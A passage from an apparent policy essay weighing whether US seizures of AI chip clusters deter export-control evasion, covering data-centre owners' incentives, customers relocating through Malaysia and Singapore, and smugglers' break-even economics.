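Supporters of seizure can argue that it would mainly affect companies whose chips are never seized. A data centre owner with a $140 million cluster has a lot to lose and can usually find another customer. Suppose it could prevent a seizure by spending $1 million a year on checking its customers. The checks would pay for themselves if the risk of losing the cluster without them was more than about 0.7 per cent a year. Lenders could also make the checks a condition of a loan.

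The changes at Megaupload's competitors give this argument some support. Lenders have also become more cautious about data centres with Chinese customers, although they were reacting to the November 2026 licensing rule, not a seizure.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more extreme argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, with measures ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Barnett and Scher reply that this would work only if projects were secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to watch. A data-centre company should be easier to deter than a government, because it can drop one customer and keep the rest of its business.

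Opponents of seizure can argue that customers will move, and that some data centre owners will help them. In the Malaysian case, the Chinese company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reported that when Singapore tightened its controls, the data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, which let it keep the same supplier.

The booters also seem to have become less dependent on American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second, though the second wave involved only 13 domains.

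Displacement would be especially harmful to the United States if developers responded to a seizure in Virginia by moving their clusters to an unfriendly country, beyond the reach of American warrants and orders. Other governments might also retaliate against American data centres. Cautious owners might turn away honest foreign start-ups because checking them was too much trouble.

But developers can only move to a country with enough electricity and chips, and the United States can put pressure on many of those countries. Even before the hard-drive story, it had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). Malaysia has since introduced export permits and seized servers itself. Moving abroad can also be slow and expensive, particularly if engineers have to carry their data by hand.

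Both sides may be right about different owners. An established data centre company has lenders, a reputation and other customers to protect, so even a small risk of seizure could change its behaviour. But it would probably also respond to a licensing rule or a warning letter, neither of which would leave its chips idle.

Smugglers are much harder to frighten. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, and ignoring other costs, a smuggler breaks even after losing one shipment in three:

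2/3 of shipments delivered × 1.5 times the purchase price = the original outlay

A smuggler who sells chips for twice the price he paid could lose half of them and still break even. Known US seizures amount to about one smuggled chip in 770 on the central estimate, so they would have to become hundreds of times more common before lost hardware alone made smuggling unprofitable. The risk of prison may matter more to the people who handle the shipments, but a developer whose managers stay abroad can hire others to take that risk.
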